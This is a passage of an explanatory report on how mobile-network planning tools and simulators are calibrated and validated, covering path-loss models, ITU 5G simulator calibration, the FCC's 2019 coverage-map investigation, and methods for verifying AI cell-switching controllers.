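Empirical models are curves fitted to measurements. *Channel Estimation via Loss Field* (2023) traces the Okumura-Hata model to measurements from Tokyo in the 1960s and describes the COST-231 Hata model as extending it to data from some European cities. COST-231 Hata needs only the frequency, the distance, the heights of the two antennas and the type of area. With a mast antenna at 30 metres, the predicted loss grows by about 35 dB per tenfold increase in distance, as in the example above.

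These models have published ranges of use. For COST-231 Hata, Tarhouni and colleagues list frequencies of 1,500 to 2,000 MHz, distances of 1 to 20 km and mast antennas between 30 and 200 metres high. These ranges don't fully describe where a model is valid. *Channel Estimation via Loss Field* treats the places where the measurements were made as the most critical restriction, and planners have no formula for checking whether a new suburb resembles 1960s Tokyo, where the original measurements were made.

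Terrain-based models use the height of the ground between the mast and the phone. The best known is the Longley-Rice model, which calculates how hills block, reflect and bend the signal. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences (2016), a US government laboratory, says the model is based on electromagnetic theory and on statistics of terrain and radio measurements. It predicts the median signal loss and how much the signal varies in time and space. Its developers compared its predictions with measurements, including some made with low antennas in six US states, to determine where the model applied (Longley and Reasoner, 1970, *Comparison of Propagation Measurements with Predicted Values*).

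Outside those limits the errors can be very large. Drive tests presented at the Wireless Innovation Forum, an industry group, used transmitters at several heights on and inside a tall building. The measured loss was on average 29.8 dB higher than the Longley-Rice prediction, so the real signal was roughly a thousand times weaker. Much of the gap is probably because the model's inputs describe the ground and the air but not the surrounding buildings.

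Ray tracing does include buildings. The simulator takes a three-dimensional map, sends many narrow rays from the mast and follows each one as it reflects off walls, bends round corners and scatters. It then adds up the energy that reaches the phone. This needs far more computing than a formula, as well as a detailed map and the electrical properties of the walls. Those properties come from measurements too, and the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences says all such models "mix determinism with empiricisms".

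### Tuning a model to drive tests

In a drive test, engineers measure a network's signal from a moving vehicle and record the location of each reading. They subtract the received power from the transmitted power (with the antenna gain included) to get the real path loss at each point. To tune the log-distance formula, they plot this loss against the logarithm of distance and fit a straight line. The slope gives n, and the scatter of the readings around the line gives σ.

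σ therefore depends partly on the model. A model that includes terrain data can explain some of the scatter that the log-distance formula treats as random, which makes its σ smaller and allows a smaller margin. Planners typically add a correction to terrain-based models for each type of land cover, such as forest or dense housing, and choose the values that bring the average error close to zero.

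Engineers usually tune a ray-tracing simulator by adjusting the properties of the building materials. *Site-Specific RIS Deployment in Cellular Networks via Calibrated Ray Tracing* (2025) did this for a city centre of about 1.1 by 0.7 km and compared the results with the measured signal in 70 small regions. Before tuning, the simulated signal was 5.69 dB too weak on average, with a standard deviation of 5.71 dB. Tuning reduced the average error to 0.32 dB and the standard deviation to 2.57 dB. But these regions lay inside the area used for tuning, and the analysis excluded outliers, so a planner would probably see larger errors in a neighbouring district.

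*AIRMap* (2025), however, ran a ray tracer outdoors at maximum detail and got signal levels substantially different from its measurements. It reports that tuning the materials typically works in small indoor settings but does not carry over well to large outdoor areas. A map error can cause this, because no choice of material properties can make up for a building missing from the map. In *Calibration of NYURay for Ray Tracing* (2024), the tuned simulator underestimated the spread in the signal's arrival times by 20% because the map was incomplete.

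A simulator can also match measurements while getting the physics wrong. *Improving VANET Simulation Channel Model in an Urban Environment via Calibration* (2025) used an automatic search to tune a simulator of radio links between vehicles, running it thousands of times until the simulated share of delivered messages matched the real one. The paper warns that a model can match that share well even if some of its signals gain power as they travel, which is impossible. The search therefore included a severe penalty to rule this out. Without it, the tuned model would have reproduced the test data but might have failed anywhere else.

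Planners need little driving to detect an error that matters. Readings taken close together are not independent, since the same building shadows them all, and in the ETSI model the correlation between two points falls off exponentially with distance. Suppose it falls to about 37% of its value every 50 metres. Then 10,000 readings along a 10 km route provide about as much information on the model's average error as 100 independent ones. If σ is 8 dB, that is still enough to estimate the average error along the route to within about 1.6 dB at 95% confidence, and so to expose a 5 dB mistake. The drive takes an afternoon, whereas a tight bound on e would need millions of comparisons.

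### Errors in places that nobody used for tuning

A fairer check is to predict the signal in places not used for tuning. Ethier, Châteauvert and colleagues (2025) did this in *Environmental Feature Engineering and Statistical Validation for ML-Based Path Loss Prediction*, using drive tests by the UK regulator Ofcom in six places at six frequencies. They trained a small neural network on five of the places and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each place had been left out once. The network's inputs were the frequency, the distance and six measures of the obstacles on the direct line between the antennas. They also trained a version on all six places and tested it on more than 120,000 measurements from ten regions of Canada.

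*Map-Based Path Loss Prediction in Multiple Cities Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) also left out whole cities, but gave its neural network the full height profile along the path. For indoor ray tracing, *SPARC* (2026) corrected the predicted power of each path with a model that has only four adjustable weights. The table shows root-mean-square errors, which combine the average error and the scatter in one number.

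| Model | Compared with | Error (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| ITU-R P.1812, a standard terrain-based model | UK drive tests | 11.3 |
| Ethier and colleagues' network | UK drive tests in places left out of training | 7.0 |
| The same network, trained on all the UK data | Canadian drive tests | 6.7 |
| *Map-Based Path Loss Prediction in Multiple Cities Using Convolutional Neural Networks* | Cities left out of training, links under 45 km | 7.4 |
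| Ray tracing before correction, from *SPARC* | Received power in factories | 9.7 |
| Ray tracing after correction, from *SPARC* | Received power in factories | 3.4 |

An error of around 7 dB in an unfamiliar area is therefore a good result, since a standard model without local tuning can have an error well above 10 dB. In the UK tests, the network's error ranged from 6.3 dB in Southampton to 7.8 dB in Stevenage, where Ethier and colleagues suspect that more modern buildings made prediction harder. The Canadian result is the most convincing in the table because other people made the measurements, on another continent.

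A single error figure doesn't separate a model's consistent bias from its random scatter, and a planner needs to know both. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 7 dB and the planner keeps a margin of 5.9 dB. If the error is all random scatter, that margin gives 80% reliability. If the model is instead 5 dB too optimistic everywhere, with 4.9 dB of scatter, the root-mean-square error is still 7 dB, but reliability falls to 57%. A planner can't tell which case applies from studies that report only the combined figure, but can find out with a local drive test.

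Ethier and colleagues used only measurements at least 6 dB above the receiver's noise. This is sensible because weaker readings are unreliable, but it excludes the places with the worst signal, where an optimistic prediction would do most harm.

Drive tests also cover some situations much better than others. In most drive tests, the transmitter is high up and the receiver is near the ground. *Reciprocity-Aware Convolutional Neural Networks for Map-Based Path Loss Prediction* (2025) reports high errors when a neural network trained on such data predicts the same links with transmitter and receiver swapped, although the swap doesn't change the real path loss. The neural network had learned the usual placement of transmitter and receiver as well as the physics.

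Some studies test their models against simulated data instead of real measurements. In *Effective outdoor pathloss prediction* (2026), the "ground truth" for one of the two test datasets is the output of a ray tracer run on a map of central Tokyo. A small error on that dataset shows that the faster model imitates the ray tracer well, but it doesn't include the ray tracer's own error. Open measurements reduce the need for simulated test data. *The Vienna 4G/5G Drive-Test Dataset* (2026) publishes city-wide measurements with data on the masts and a three-dimensional city model, so that anyone can compare a ray tracer with the same real signals.

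### Adding interference, traffic and scheduling

A phone with a strong signal can still be slow if neighbouring masts interfere or too many people share the cell. Engineers study these effects with system-level simulators, which model many masts and phones at once.

A typical run begins by placing the masts and scattering phones at random. For each pair, the simulator determines whether the phone has a clear view of the mast. In the ETSI model of a city street, the probability of a clear view at 100 metres is about 23%. The simulator then calculates the path loss, draws a value for shadowing and adds rapid fluctuations caused by overlapping reflections. Each phone connects to a mast, usually the one it receives most strongly, and signals from the others count as interference. The simulator calculates the ratio of the wanted signal to interference plus noise, known as SINR. A traffic model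 sets when each phone needs data, and a scheduler, the software that shares out the spectrum, selects which phone to serve. The result is a distribution of speeds across the phones. Some simulators, including the one in *AI-Ready Energy Modelling for Next Generation RAN* (2024), also estimate energy use, and researchers use them to test AI controllers.

Interference changes which path loss errors matter. If a model understates every path loss by 5 dB, both the wanted signal and the interference come out 5 dB too strong, and in a busy network their ratio hardly changes. An error that affects only distant masts is much more harmful because it changes the interference but not the wanted signal.

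*Missed Interferers in Ray-Traced Radio Maps* (2026) compares a ray-traced map of coverage for low-flying aircraft with a deterministic reference calculation. The ray tracer sent out a limited number of rays, and even in the squares they reached, the map missed most of the distant interferers. For flights at 100 metres and a strict SINR threshold, the map showed 63.7% coverage, compared with 37.5% in the reference. At 50 metres with a looser threshold, it showed 59.1% instead of 74.9%, because squares that no ray reached counted as having no service. Two further runs with different random numbers changed the coverage by less than 0.01%, so a repeatability check would not have revealed these errors.

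This is a failure of code verification, and drive tests on the ground might never have revealed it.

### How companies calibrate simulators against each other

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, decides which technologies officially count as 5G or 6G. A candidate must meet minimum performance requirements before anyone has built a full network with it, so much of the evidence comes from system-level simulation. When 3GPP prepared its 5G submission, about 20 companies first checked that their simulators gave similar results.

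Companies in 3GPP began calibrating their simulators for the IMT-2020 self evaluation in September 2017 and published a final summary in March 2018. According to 3GPP's *Summary of calibration results for IMT-2020 self evaluation* (2018), every company had to use the same baseline settings. In the dense urban case at 4 GHz, for example, the masts stood 200 metres apart with antennas at 25 metres, 80% of the phones were indoors, and every phone always had data waiting. The companies compared the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) on the link from mast to phone and the coupling gain, which combines path loss with the effect of the antennas.

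Pica (2018) summarises the outcome for Qualcomm in *Self-Evaluation*. Each case had 12 to 20 sets of results, and the median SINR was typically within 1 to 2 dB of the average across companies. Agreement was closest for an indoor case at 4 GHz, where all results were within 0.4 dB, and loosest for dense urban areas at 30 GHz, where they were within 2.4 dB.

This agreement is useful evidence that the companies programmed the same model correctly. A mistake in one simulator, such as antennas pointed the wrong way, would have made its results stand out. But the companies shared the channel model, the layout and the traffic, so an error in any of those would have shifted all the results together. According to the ETSI document, its rural path-loss formula above 7 GHz was validated with a single measurement campaign at 24 GHz. Even if twenty simulators agreed to within a decibel about a rural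 network at 10 GHz, that campaign would still be the only evidence that the formula holds in real countryside.

Agreement between simulators is stronger evidence when the simulators have different origins. Nomor Research ran a major share of the system-level simulations for one of the independent groups that evaluated 5G for the ITU. It reports that it calibrated its simulator against 3GPP's results and found the two well aligned. This calibration makes its later results easier to compare with 3GPP's, but also somewhat less independent of them.

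The ITU in effect accepts simulation for comparing candidate technologies under common conditions, but not for predicting the performance customers will get. The ITU's draft *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interfaces* (2017) states that the requirements are not intended to describe how a technology might perform in actual deployments. The agency repeated the point for 6G in a statement printed in THISDAY's *ITU Sets Technical Requirements to Evaluate 6G Radio Interfaces, Pushes for Approval* (2026).

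The same approach continues for 6G. Lee reports in *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization* that the responsible ITU group finalised its draft evaluation guidelines in June 2026. Evaluators will use simulation, mathematical analysis and inspection of the design, with seven standard test environments. The first submissions are due from February 2027.

### Surveys of published network simulations

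Academic researchers also rely on simulated networks, but their papers often leave out details needed to judge or repeat the results. *Do Not Trust All Simulation Studies Of Telecommunication Networks* (Pawlikowski, 2003) reports a survey of 2,246 papers on networks published between 1992 and 1998. Slightly more than half used simulation, and about 77% of those gave no sign that anyone had analysed the random error in the results, even though the survey counted a plain average as an analysis. A similar share didn't say whether the simulation covered a fixed period or was meant to show long-run behaviour, so other researchers could not repeat the work.

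*MANET Simulation Studies* (Kurkowski, Camp and Colagrosso, 2005) examined 151 papers from a leading conference on mobile ad hoc networks, in which devices pass messages to each other without masts. Of these papers, 114 used simulation. None of the 114 stated that its code was available, and 34 did not name the simulator. Only 14 of the 112 papers with plots showed confidence intervals. Of the 61 scenarios that were fully described, only two matched each other. In one of the others, the radios had such a long range that messages needed fewer than two hops on average, so the scenario hardly tested how messages find a route.

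Kurkowski and colleagues mistakenly treat all of the earlier survey's roughly 2,200 papers as simulation studies, so the 77% amounts to about 1,700 papers instead of fewer than 900. The error doesn't change the percentage.

*VANETs' research over the past decade* (Cavalcanti, de Souza and colleagues) repeated the exercise in 2018 for networks that connect vehicles. It covered 283 papers from 2007 to 2017, 210 of which used simulation. Confidence intervals had become more common, at about 35%, but only one paper made clear whether its code or data was available. Of the 214 papers that used a radio propagation model, only 39% named it. The choice of model can change the predicted signal by 10 dB or more, so readers of the other papers could not judge whether the results applied to any real street.

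Two other studies that Cavalcanti and colleagues describe reached similar conclusions. One, from 2004, compared simulations with radio measurements and found that common assumptions, such as that a transmitter covers a perfect circle, were unrealistic. About 80% of the papers it surveyed used unrealistic radio models. The other, published in 2014, reviewed more than 8,300 telecommunications papers from 2007 to 2009 and found no significant improvement since Pawlikowski's survey. Cavalcanti and colleagues hoped that online repositories would change this, and a count of papers from the 2020s would show whether they have.

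The surveys mostly counted what researchers reported, so they don't show how many of the results were wrong. An operator's planning department also differs from an academic author, because customers complain if its simulator is badly wrong, and the department can send out a van to find out why.

### What planning tools have earned trust for

That feedback is probably the main reason operators can rely on planning tools. The physics of radio waves is well known and does not change when an operator builds a mast, so measurements from one year remain useful the next. Checking a prediction is inexpensive, and operators can repeat the check whenever they change frequency or move into a new kind of area. Coverage maps can still be seriously wrong if nobody outside the company checks them, as a US investigation found in 2019.

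The predictions are also easier to get right than those in a safety proof. The tool predicts what share of places will have coverage, so one unexpected dead spot does not prove it wrong. It does not use the path loss predicted for one street to predict the next, so errors do not accumulate step by step as they do in the (1−e)^n bound. When the tool is wrong, engineers can usually tilt an antenna, raise the power or add a cell, and the mistake results in extra expense and some dropped calls.

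Engineers can therefore trust a tuned planning tool for choosing sites, comparing layouts and estimating how many masts an area needs, at the frequencies and in the types of terrain where they have measured its error. It is not good evidence that a particular house will have a signal, because its prediction for any one house can be several decibels off.

This trust does not extend to very high reliability. If a hospital alarm has to get through in 99.9% of places and σ is 8 dB, the margin must be 24.7 dB. If σ is really 9 dB, the share of places without service triples to 0.3%, whereas with a target of 80%, the same error would lower coverage only to 77%. If losses are 5 dB higher than predicted, the share without service is about seven times the intended 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that shadowing still follows a normal distribution three standard deviations from the average. Few readings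 fall that far out, and drive tests tend to discard the weakest of them.

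## The 2019 US test of mobile coverage maps

In 2018 the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), used predictions from carriers' planning tools to decide which parts of the country could receive a subsidy. It then sent staff to measure the networks. The FCC's *Mobility Fund Phase II Coverage Maps Investigation Staff Report*, published in December 2019, concluded that Verizon, T-Mobile and US Cellular had probably overstated their coverage.

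### What the carriers had to predict

The subsidy scheme, Mobility Fund Phase II, budgeted $4.53 billion over ten years for places where no carrier offered 4G without a subsidy. The FCC therefore needed a map of existing 4G coverage. Carriers had used different definitions of coverage in the FCC's older data collection. The FCC's *Connect America Fund; Universal Service Reform—Mobility Fund* (2017) introduced a common definition. A carrier could claim an area if its model predicted downloads of at least 5 megabits per second (Mbps), with 80% probability at the cell edge and 30% cell loading.

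Cell loading is the share of a mast's capacity that is in use. Busier masts interfere more with one another, so assuming a lower loading makes the predicted coverage larger. The FCC calculated that an 80% probability of coverage at the cell's edge corresponds to about 92% over the whole cell. The maps assumed the phone was outdoors, and carriers had to use their normal business settings for anything the rules left open, such as how much signal a forest absorbs. An engineer had to certify each map under penalty of perjury, but carriers did not have to submit measurements.

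The FCC chose a probability of 80% partly to direct the subsidy to places with no 4G. An industry proposal had asked for a higher probability and 50% loading, which would have shrunk the coverage shown on the maps and made more places eligible. The FCC rejected it because it expected much of the money would then go to improving weak 4G.

Under the FCC's *Procedures for the Mobility Fund Phase II Challenge Process* (2018), staff merged all carriers' maps, and a place was ineligible for subsidy if any of them showed unsubsidised coverage there. Carriers and local governments could challenge this with speed tests. Each slow test counted for the area within 400 metres of it, and these areas together had to cover at least 75% of the disputed part of a one-kilometre square. US Cellular, a regional carrier, spent over $2 million on such tests. Its vice president for federal affairs told Congress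 that the tests had covered only a small fraction of the areas it wanted to check (Spellmeyer, *Written Statement of Grant B. Spellmeyer*, 2019).

Challengers submitted 20.8 million tests. Of the 15.9 million that counted as certified and inside claimed coverage, 87% were slower than 5 Mbps. But the FCC found serious faults in the data. One challenger's 72,877 tests in Kansas connected to a server in France, and all of them failed. One phone ran 187,182 tests, of which only 35 reached 5 Mbps. Where staff and challengers tested within 100 metres of each other, 55% of the staff's tests reached the required speed, compared with 22% of the challengers'. Some challengers were rural carriers that could have bid for the subsidy, so they had a reason to look for bad coverage.

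### The FCC's own tests

Over five months, FCC agents drove nearly 10,000 miles on six routes through 12 states. A phone mounted in the vehicle ran a speed test about every 20 seconds, which produced 24,649 drive tests. The agents also ran 5,916 stationary tests with the phone outside the vehicle, usually for one to two hours at a time. The FCC counts 42 stationary sites, but counts a site twice if agents tested two carriers there.

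| Carrier | Drive tests | Reached 5 Mbps | No 4G signal | Stationary sites where at least 80% of tests reached 5 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 16,298 | 64.3% | 16.2% | 13 of 30 |
| T-Mobile | 6,095 | 63.2% | 21.3% | 4 of 7 |
| US Cellular | 2,256 | 45.0% | 38.0% | 3 of 5 |
| All three | 24,649 | 62.3% | about 19% | 20 of 42 |

All these tests were inside areas where the carrier claimed coverage. No carrier reached 80% on any route in the drive tests, and the best result was 74.6%, for Verizon in Montana. Every test failed at eight of the stationary sites, although four of those were in Arizona, where agents ran only three to five tests at each.

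Coverage could differ completely between carriers at the same spot. In Chester, Vermont, all 169 tests on US Cellular's network succeeded and all 155 on Verizon's failed. In Brattleboro, about 50 km away, all 164 tests on US Cellular's network failed, while 89% of those on Verizon's succeeded.

T-Mobile had earlier said that its files "more likely understate" its coverage, according to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fires back against ‘misrepresentations’ of coverage data*. After the investigation, the company disputed some of the FCC's measurements, pointing to more than 130 results in Alabama where the speed did not fit the signal strength, according to a news article that MacSurfer reposted. Counting 130 of them as successes would raise T-Mobile's success rate in Alabama only from 67% to 70%.

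### Comparing 62% with an 80% target

The FCC reasoned that tests spread evenly over a cell should succeed 92% of the time, and tests along its edge 80% of the time. The agents followed roads, so their tests were not evenly spread, but at least 80% should still have succeeded.

The 62.3% figure alone does not prove that the maps were wrong, because the maps described a phone outdoors and the drive tests used a phone in a moving car. Verizon made this point, and the FCC acknowledged that a car causes extra signal loss. Suppose an outdoor map of the planners' example cell, with 8 dB of shadowing, is exactly right. The extra loss that the ETSI model gives for a phone in a car would reduce the share of places with service from 80% to about 40% at the edge, and from 92% to about 66% over the whole cell. A drive test of an accurate map could therefore produce a result not far from 62.3%, although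 a phone on a dashboard may lose less signal than the model gives.

The FCC also chose its routes largely because people had complained about coverage there. Even an accurate map is wrong in some places, and following complaints would lead the agents to those places. The 62.3% is therefore not an estimate of the maps' national accuracy.

The missing 4G signals are harder to explain. Success rates fell below 80% once the signal was weaker than −105 dBm, but the FCC's chart of 4G tests continues down to −130 dBm, so a phone can evidently stay on 4G with a signal much too weak for 5 Mbps. In the example cell, being in a car would leave only about 3% of phones at the edge more than 20 dB short of the required signal, yet between 16% and 38% of the tests found no 4G at all. A temporary problem is also unlikely, because agents drove most routes more than once and still found long stretches with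 slow service or none.

About three-quarters of the tests in US Cellular's 38% ran on an older 2G or 3G network. The FCC notes that congestion can push a phone off 4G even where 4G exists, so some of these tests may not indicate missing coverage. Without the 2G and 3G tests, US Cellular's success rate rises from 45.0% to 62.7%, close to the other two carriers' rates. But if the phones switched because there was no 4G signal, those tests belong in the count, since the map showed 4G coverage there.

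The stationary tests avoid the problem of the car. On the last four routes, staff had chosen the sites in advance near the edge of each carrier's coverage, where 80% is the right success rate to compare against. About 73% of these tests succeeded. There were only 31 combinations of site and carrier, with success rates from 0 to 100%, so the margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points either way and the result is not clearly below 80%.

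The FCC's test was stricter than a planner's 80% standard because it expected a success rate of at least 80% at every site. A planner's 80% means that about four out of five places at the edge of coverage have service. Because hills and buildings don't move, the fifth may never have it.

### What went wrong

FCC staff could not explain every discrepancy, but they suggested three causes. Some models may have set the signal strength needed for 5 Mbps too low. Some may have left out limits elsewhere in the network, such as backhaul, the link between a mast and the rest of the network. And some may have represented local terrain, vegetation and buildings poorly.

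Only poor treatment of the surroundings is a fault in the propagation model itself. According to IEEE ComSoc's *FCC*, a news post from an engineering society, an FCC official blamed the models. The official said that the carriers had used industry-standard propagation models and that the tests showed these did not match experience on the ground. That claim goes further than the evidence, because download speed depends on much more than path loss. The signal at which 80% of tests succeeded was about −115 dBm on T-Mobile's network and −100 dBm on US Cellular's, so a carrier could predict the signal correctly and still be wrong about the speed.

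Tests in Scobey, Montana, show how hard it is to find the cause of slow speeds. None of the 143 tests on T-Mobile's network reached 5 Mbps, but nearly all downloaded some data. The cause could be a weak signal or a slow backhaul link. Rural carriers had already accused T-Mobile of having slow backhaul in Montana.

Verizon had also not modelled the link from the phone back to the mast. A phone has to acknowledge the data it receives, so it cannot download anything if its signal doesn't reach the mast. Verizon estimated that phones throughout its claimed area could upload at 115 kilobits per second or more, which it considered enough. The FCC rejected Verizon's argument that the rules prohibited it from modelling this link, but could not show that the omission had made much difference. US Cellular had considered both directions, as the rules required, and still had the worst drive-test results.

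US Cellular blamed the rules. Three months before the staff report came out, Spellmeyer told Congress that the parameters were "too loose". He said using 80% instead of 90% in a rural cell increased the radius by about 27% and the area by about 60%. The standard planning formula gives similar results. With 8 dB of shadowing, 80% needs 3.5 dB less margin than 90%, which increases the example cell's radius by 26% and its area by 59%. After the report, the company called the findings "no surprise" and said it had "faithfully implemented" the requirements, according to IEEE ComSoc.

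Spellmeyer's argument explains why the maps showed more coverage than customers would expect, but not why the tests failed. The FCC judged the maps by the looser standard, and tests at the edge of an accurate map drawn to an 80% standard should still succeed 80% of the time. The assumed 30% loading is a more likely cause, because predicted speeds are too high wherever masts are busier than that. The two sides also disagreed about normal practice. The FCC said carriers typically planned for 75% at the edge when building in new areas, whereas Spellmeyer said US Cellular engineered its networks to the bill's standard of 90%.

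Under the common standard, AT&T, Sprint and T-Mobile reported 18% to 19% less coverage than in their older filings, while Verizon and US Cellular reported slightly more. FCC engineers thought AT&T's new map looked more realistic, but they did not drive-test its network. T-Mobile did no better than Verizon in the drive tests, so reporting less coverage did not guarantee an accurate map.

Carriers also had an incentive to claim more coverage, because claiming an area could keep a subsidised competitor out of it. The staff report does not show that anyone overstated coverage deliberately, and the FCC official said the investigation had not established a clear violation of a specific rule. But each carrier chose its own values for fading and for losses from vegetation and buildings. If several values were defensible, it could enlarge its coverage map without lying by choosing the most optimistic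 one.

### Why planning accuracy was not enough

A carrier that plans its own network bears the consequences of its mistakes. In the subsidy scheme, a carrier that wrongly claimed to cover an area lost nothing, while the area's residents could lose the chance of support for ten years. The FCC also had a harder question to answer than a network planner does, because it needed to know whether a particular square kilometre had service, not just what share of places did.

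Merging the maps made optimistic errors worse. If three carriers each wrongly claimed 10% of the unserved squares, independently and at random, about 27% of those squares would become ineligible. A pessimistic error by one carrier would have no effect on a square that another carrier correctly claimed.

The FCC knew in 2017 that predicted signal strength might not match measurements closely in a particular area. It responded by asking for predictions of download speed, since speed is what customers notice. That made validation even more important, because speed also depends on traffic and backhaul. In effect, the FCC accredited the planning tools for a new use based on an engineer's signature, and left challengers to validate the predictions afterwards.

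### New rules and the maps in 2026

The FCC cancelled the scheme and planned a $9 billion 5G fund in its place. It issued a warning about future filings instead of penalising the carriers, according to Speed Matters' *FCC investigation finds Verizon and T-Mobile exaggerated coverage maps*. Under the FCC's *Establishing a 5G Fund for Rural America* (2020), the agency had to wait for better coverage data before choosing eligible areas, even though this would delay the auction. Verizon and US Cellular had both suggested that the data in the old maps did not reflect their actual networks, as the FCC noted when it proposed to publish the maps in *Rural Broadband Auctions Task Force Proposes to Release Mobility Fund Phase II* (2020).

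Congress passed the Broadband DATA Act in March 2020. The bill that Spellmeyer had supported called for 90% probability at the cell edge, 50% loading and an upload speed of 1 Mbps. The FCC's *Establishing the Digital Opportunity Data Collection* (2026) describes the rules that followed. The FCC created audits and a process for verifying carriers' data in 2020, set requirements for challenges in 2021, and added technical rules for mobile challenges and crowdsourced tests in 2022. In 2024 it based its detailed plans for the 5G fund on the new maps and expressed confidence in the improved data.

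More recent changes have reduced the burden on carriers. Since June 2025, qualified engineers have been able to certify maps without a professional engineer's licence. In May 2026, the FCC simplified its verification and audit procedures and asked for comments on further changes, including to mobile challenges. Casper (2026), in *Industry Wants More Changes to FCC’s Broadband Data Collection*, reports that trade groups disagree about how much a carrier should have to do to restore coverage that the FCC has removed from the map.

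Complaints about the maps, which cover fixed as well as mobile broadband, have continued. *Senate Passes Bill for Broadband Mapping* (2026), a post on the telecoms consultancy blog POTs and PANs, reports that the Senate has passed a bill that would require the FCC to carry out a major review of its mapping system. The post expresses doubt that the maps can ever be close to perfect. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommended that the FCC work with smaller communities and providers on challenges, according to Law360's *GAO Says FCC Needs To Ease Broadband Map Issues*. The GAO report records that the FCC agreed.

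Audits and challenges give the FCC more ways to find errors, but having them does not show how accurate the mobile maps now are. To measure that, the FCC could repeat the drive tests on randomly chosen roads and compare the results with predictions for a phone in a car.

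## Verifying AI controllers for mobile networks

Equipment makers and operators are now trying another new use for planning tools, besides the US coverage maps. They use a simulator to predict what will happen when an AI controller changes a network's settings while people are using it. A typical task for the controller is to save energy by switching cells off at quiet times without cutting users' service.

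### How cell switching works

A mast usually covers the same ground on several frequency bands, and engineers count each band in each direction as a separate cell. One cell stays on to provide coverage, while the others add capacity at busy times. *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ericsson and other companies automate the switching. Simple software in the base station puts a capacity cell to sleep when its load, the share of its radio resources in use, drops below a threshold. The phones connected to it then move to other cells, mainly the coverage cell. If the coverage cell's load rises above a second threshold, the software can wake the capacity cell within seconds.

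An AI controller works above this software and adjusts the thresholds at most once every 15 minutes. It reads recent measurements, predicts how the network would respond if each capacity cell slept or stayed awake, picks a plan, and then measures again.

The specification has to define "without cutting users' service". Bouton and colleagues require that

P(a capacity cell is asleep and average throughput in the coverage cell is below 50 Mbit/s) < δ

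where δ is the probability the operator will tolerate. An average can hide a terrible result for one person: if 20 phones average 50 Mbit/s, one of them may be getting nothing. *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints* (2026) combines a minimum throughput with a limit on wrong switch-off decisions. Such limits need a clear denominator. If a cell sleeps for two hours a day and users suffer in one of them, the controller fails in 4% of all hours but in half of the hours it chose for sleep.

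To check a specification like this, a world model has to predict how much data people will want, which cells the phones from a sleeping cell will connect to, and how fast those cells will then be. A traffic forecast covers only the first of these.

### A switching rule checked in PRISM

*Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification* (Metere, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to analyse a cell-switching rule together with a small model of its surroundings. PRISM takes a description of a system that moves at random between a finite number of states, and calculates the probability that a property holds from all the states instead of sampling some of them. If a move has rate λ, the chance that it happens within time t is 1 − e^(−λt).

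The model has three cells and nine phones in fixed places, and each cell has room for five phones. A phone that turns on joins a random awake cell that covers it and has room. If there is no such cell, it wakes a sleeping one, and if it can't, it gets no service. In the base case, phones stay on for 100 time units on average and off for 10. A cell uses 1 unit of power when awake and 0.01 when asleep.

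PRISM calculated a long-run average power of 2.27 units, 24% less than keeping all three cells on. With room for six phones per cell, one cell could sleep nearly all the time. Metere and colleagues also calculated each phone's lowest probability of connecting within a given time, across all situations in which the phone is on but unconnected. Seven phones had at least a 97% chance of connecting within four time units, but the other two had only about a 50% chance within 20.

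Those two phones can reach only cell 3, which covers six phones but has room for five. When it is full, one of the five turns off about every 20 time units, so the sixth may wait a long time. The energy-saving rule contributes by sending phones that could have used cell 1 to cell 3 if cell 3 is already awake. An engineer could easily overlook this in a design review, so a model checker is useful for finding it before anyone writes the application.

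The percentages mean much less, because the researchers set every rate and power value by hand. The 97% comes almost entirely from their decision to let a phone connect to an available cell at a rate of 1 per time unit. At that rate, its chance of connecting within four units is 1 − e^(−4), or 98%, and the small chance that it turns off first explains the difference. They chose 1 partly because PRISM multiplies the rates of linked events, and multiplying by 1 leaves the other rate unchanged. The 24% saving similarly depends on the assumption that a sleeping cell uses 1% of full power. If it used 30%, the same switching would save 17%.

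The model also leaves out the radio signal. Metere and colleagues assume that every phone within a cell's area receives a good enough signal, so the path-loss errors that dominate network planning cannot occur in the model. The model uses a fixed rule rather than AI, but they suppose that an AI application could learn the probabilities of phones turning on and off and supply them to the model.

Even this small model is near the limit of the method. The paper doesn't report the number of states, but a phone that can reach two cells has six possible states (on or off, and connected to one cell, the other or neither). Nine such phones have up to 6⁹, or about ten million, combinations, and each additional phone multiplies that by six. Metere and colleagues found that the number of states grew too fast as they added phones and cells. They suggest sampling for larger networks, but note that it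 is poorly suited to long-run averages such as the power figure.

The rule they checked also differs from the one they state. In the text, a cell goes on standby when all the phones it covers are off. In the PRISM code, it goes on standby when it is serving no phones, even if phones in its area are on and connected to other cells. The second rule saves more energy and is probably the intended one, but a proof about the code would not apply to an application built from the text.

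### Checking the controller without the network

Open RAN mobile networks use standard interfaces, so an operator can install control applications from different companies. In *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) propose checking these applications while they run. They consider formal tools too slow for this, partly because each decision affects the input to the next and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps.

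Their example is a neural network that divides radio resources between three classes of service every 250 milliseconds, which is a different task from cell switching. The checker is a set of decision trees, which classify data by a series of simple comparisons. It uses a phone's data rate, packet count and queue of waiting data to infer the phone's class of service. A wrong answer may indicate that conditions have drifted away from the training data or that the controller is treating two classes alike. The checker was right 82% of the time for one controller and 91% for another. The data came from an emulated network, and the researchers supplemented part of it with synthetic samples.

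This checks only whether the controller is consistent with its training. It has no model of the network, so it cannot predict whether an action will leave anyone without service. It would also raise many false alarms. With 82% accuracy and four checks a second, it would misclassify a given phone about once every 1.4 seconds, so an operator could only use it to spot trends.

Verifying controllers one at a time leaves another gap, because controllers that are reasonable separately can interfere with each other through the resources they share (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026, *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*). For example, an energy controller might switch off a cell when a load-balancing controller is about to move phones to it. A proof about the energy controller would have to include the load balancer in its world model, and the two may come from competing companies. Belter and Głąbowski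 report that existing safeguards mostly follow fixed rules, and that some reverse a change only after service has got worse.

### Planning with a learned model

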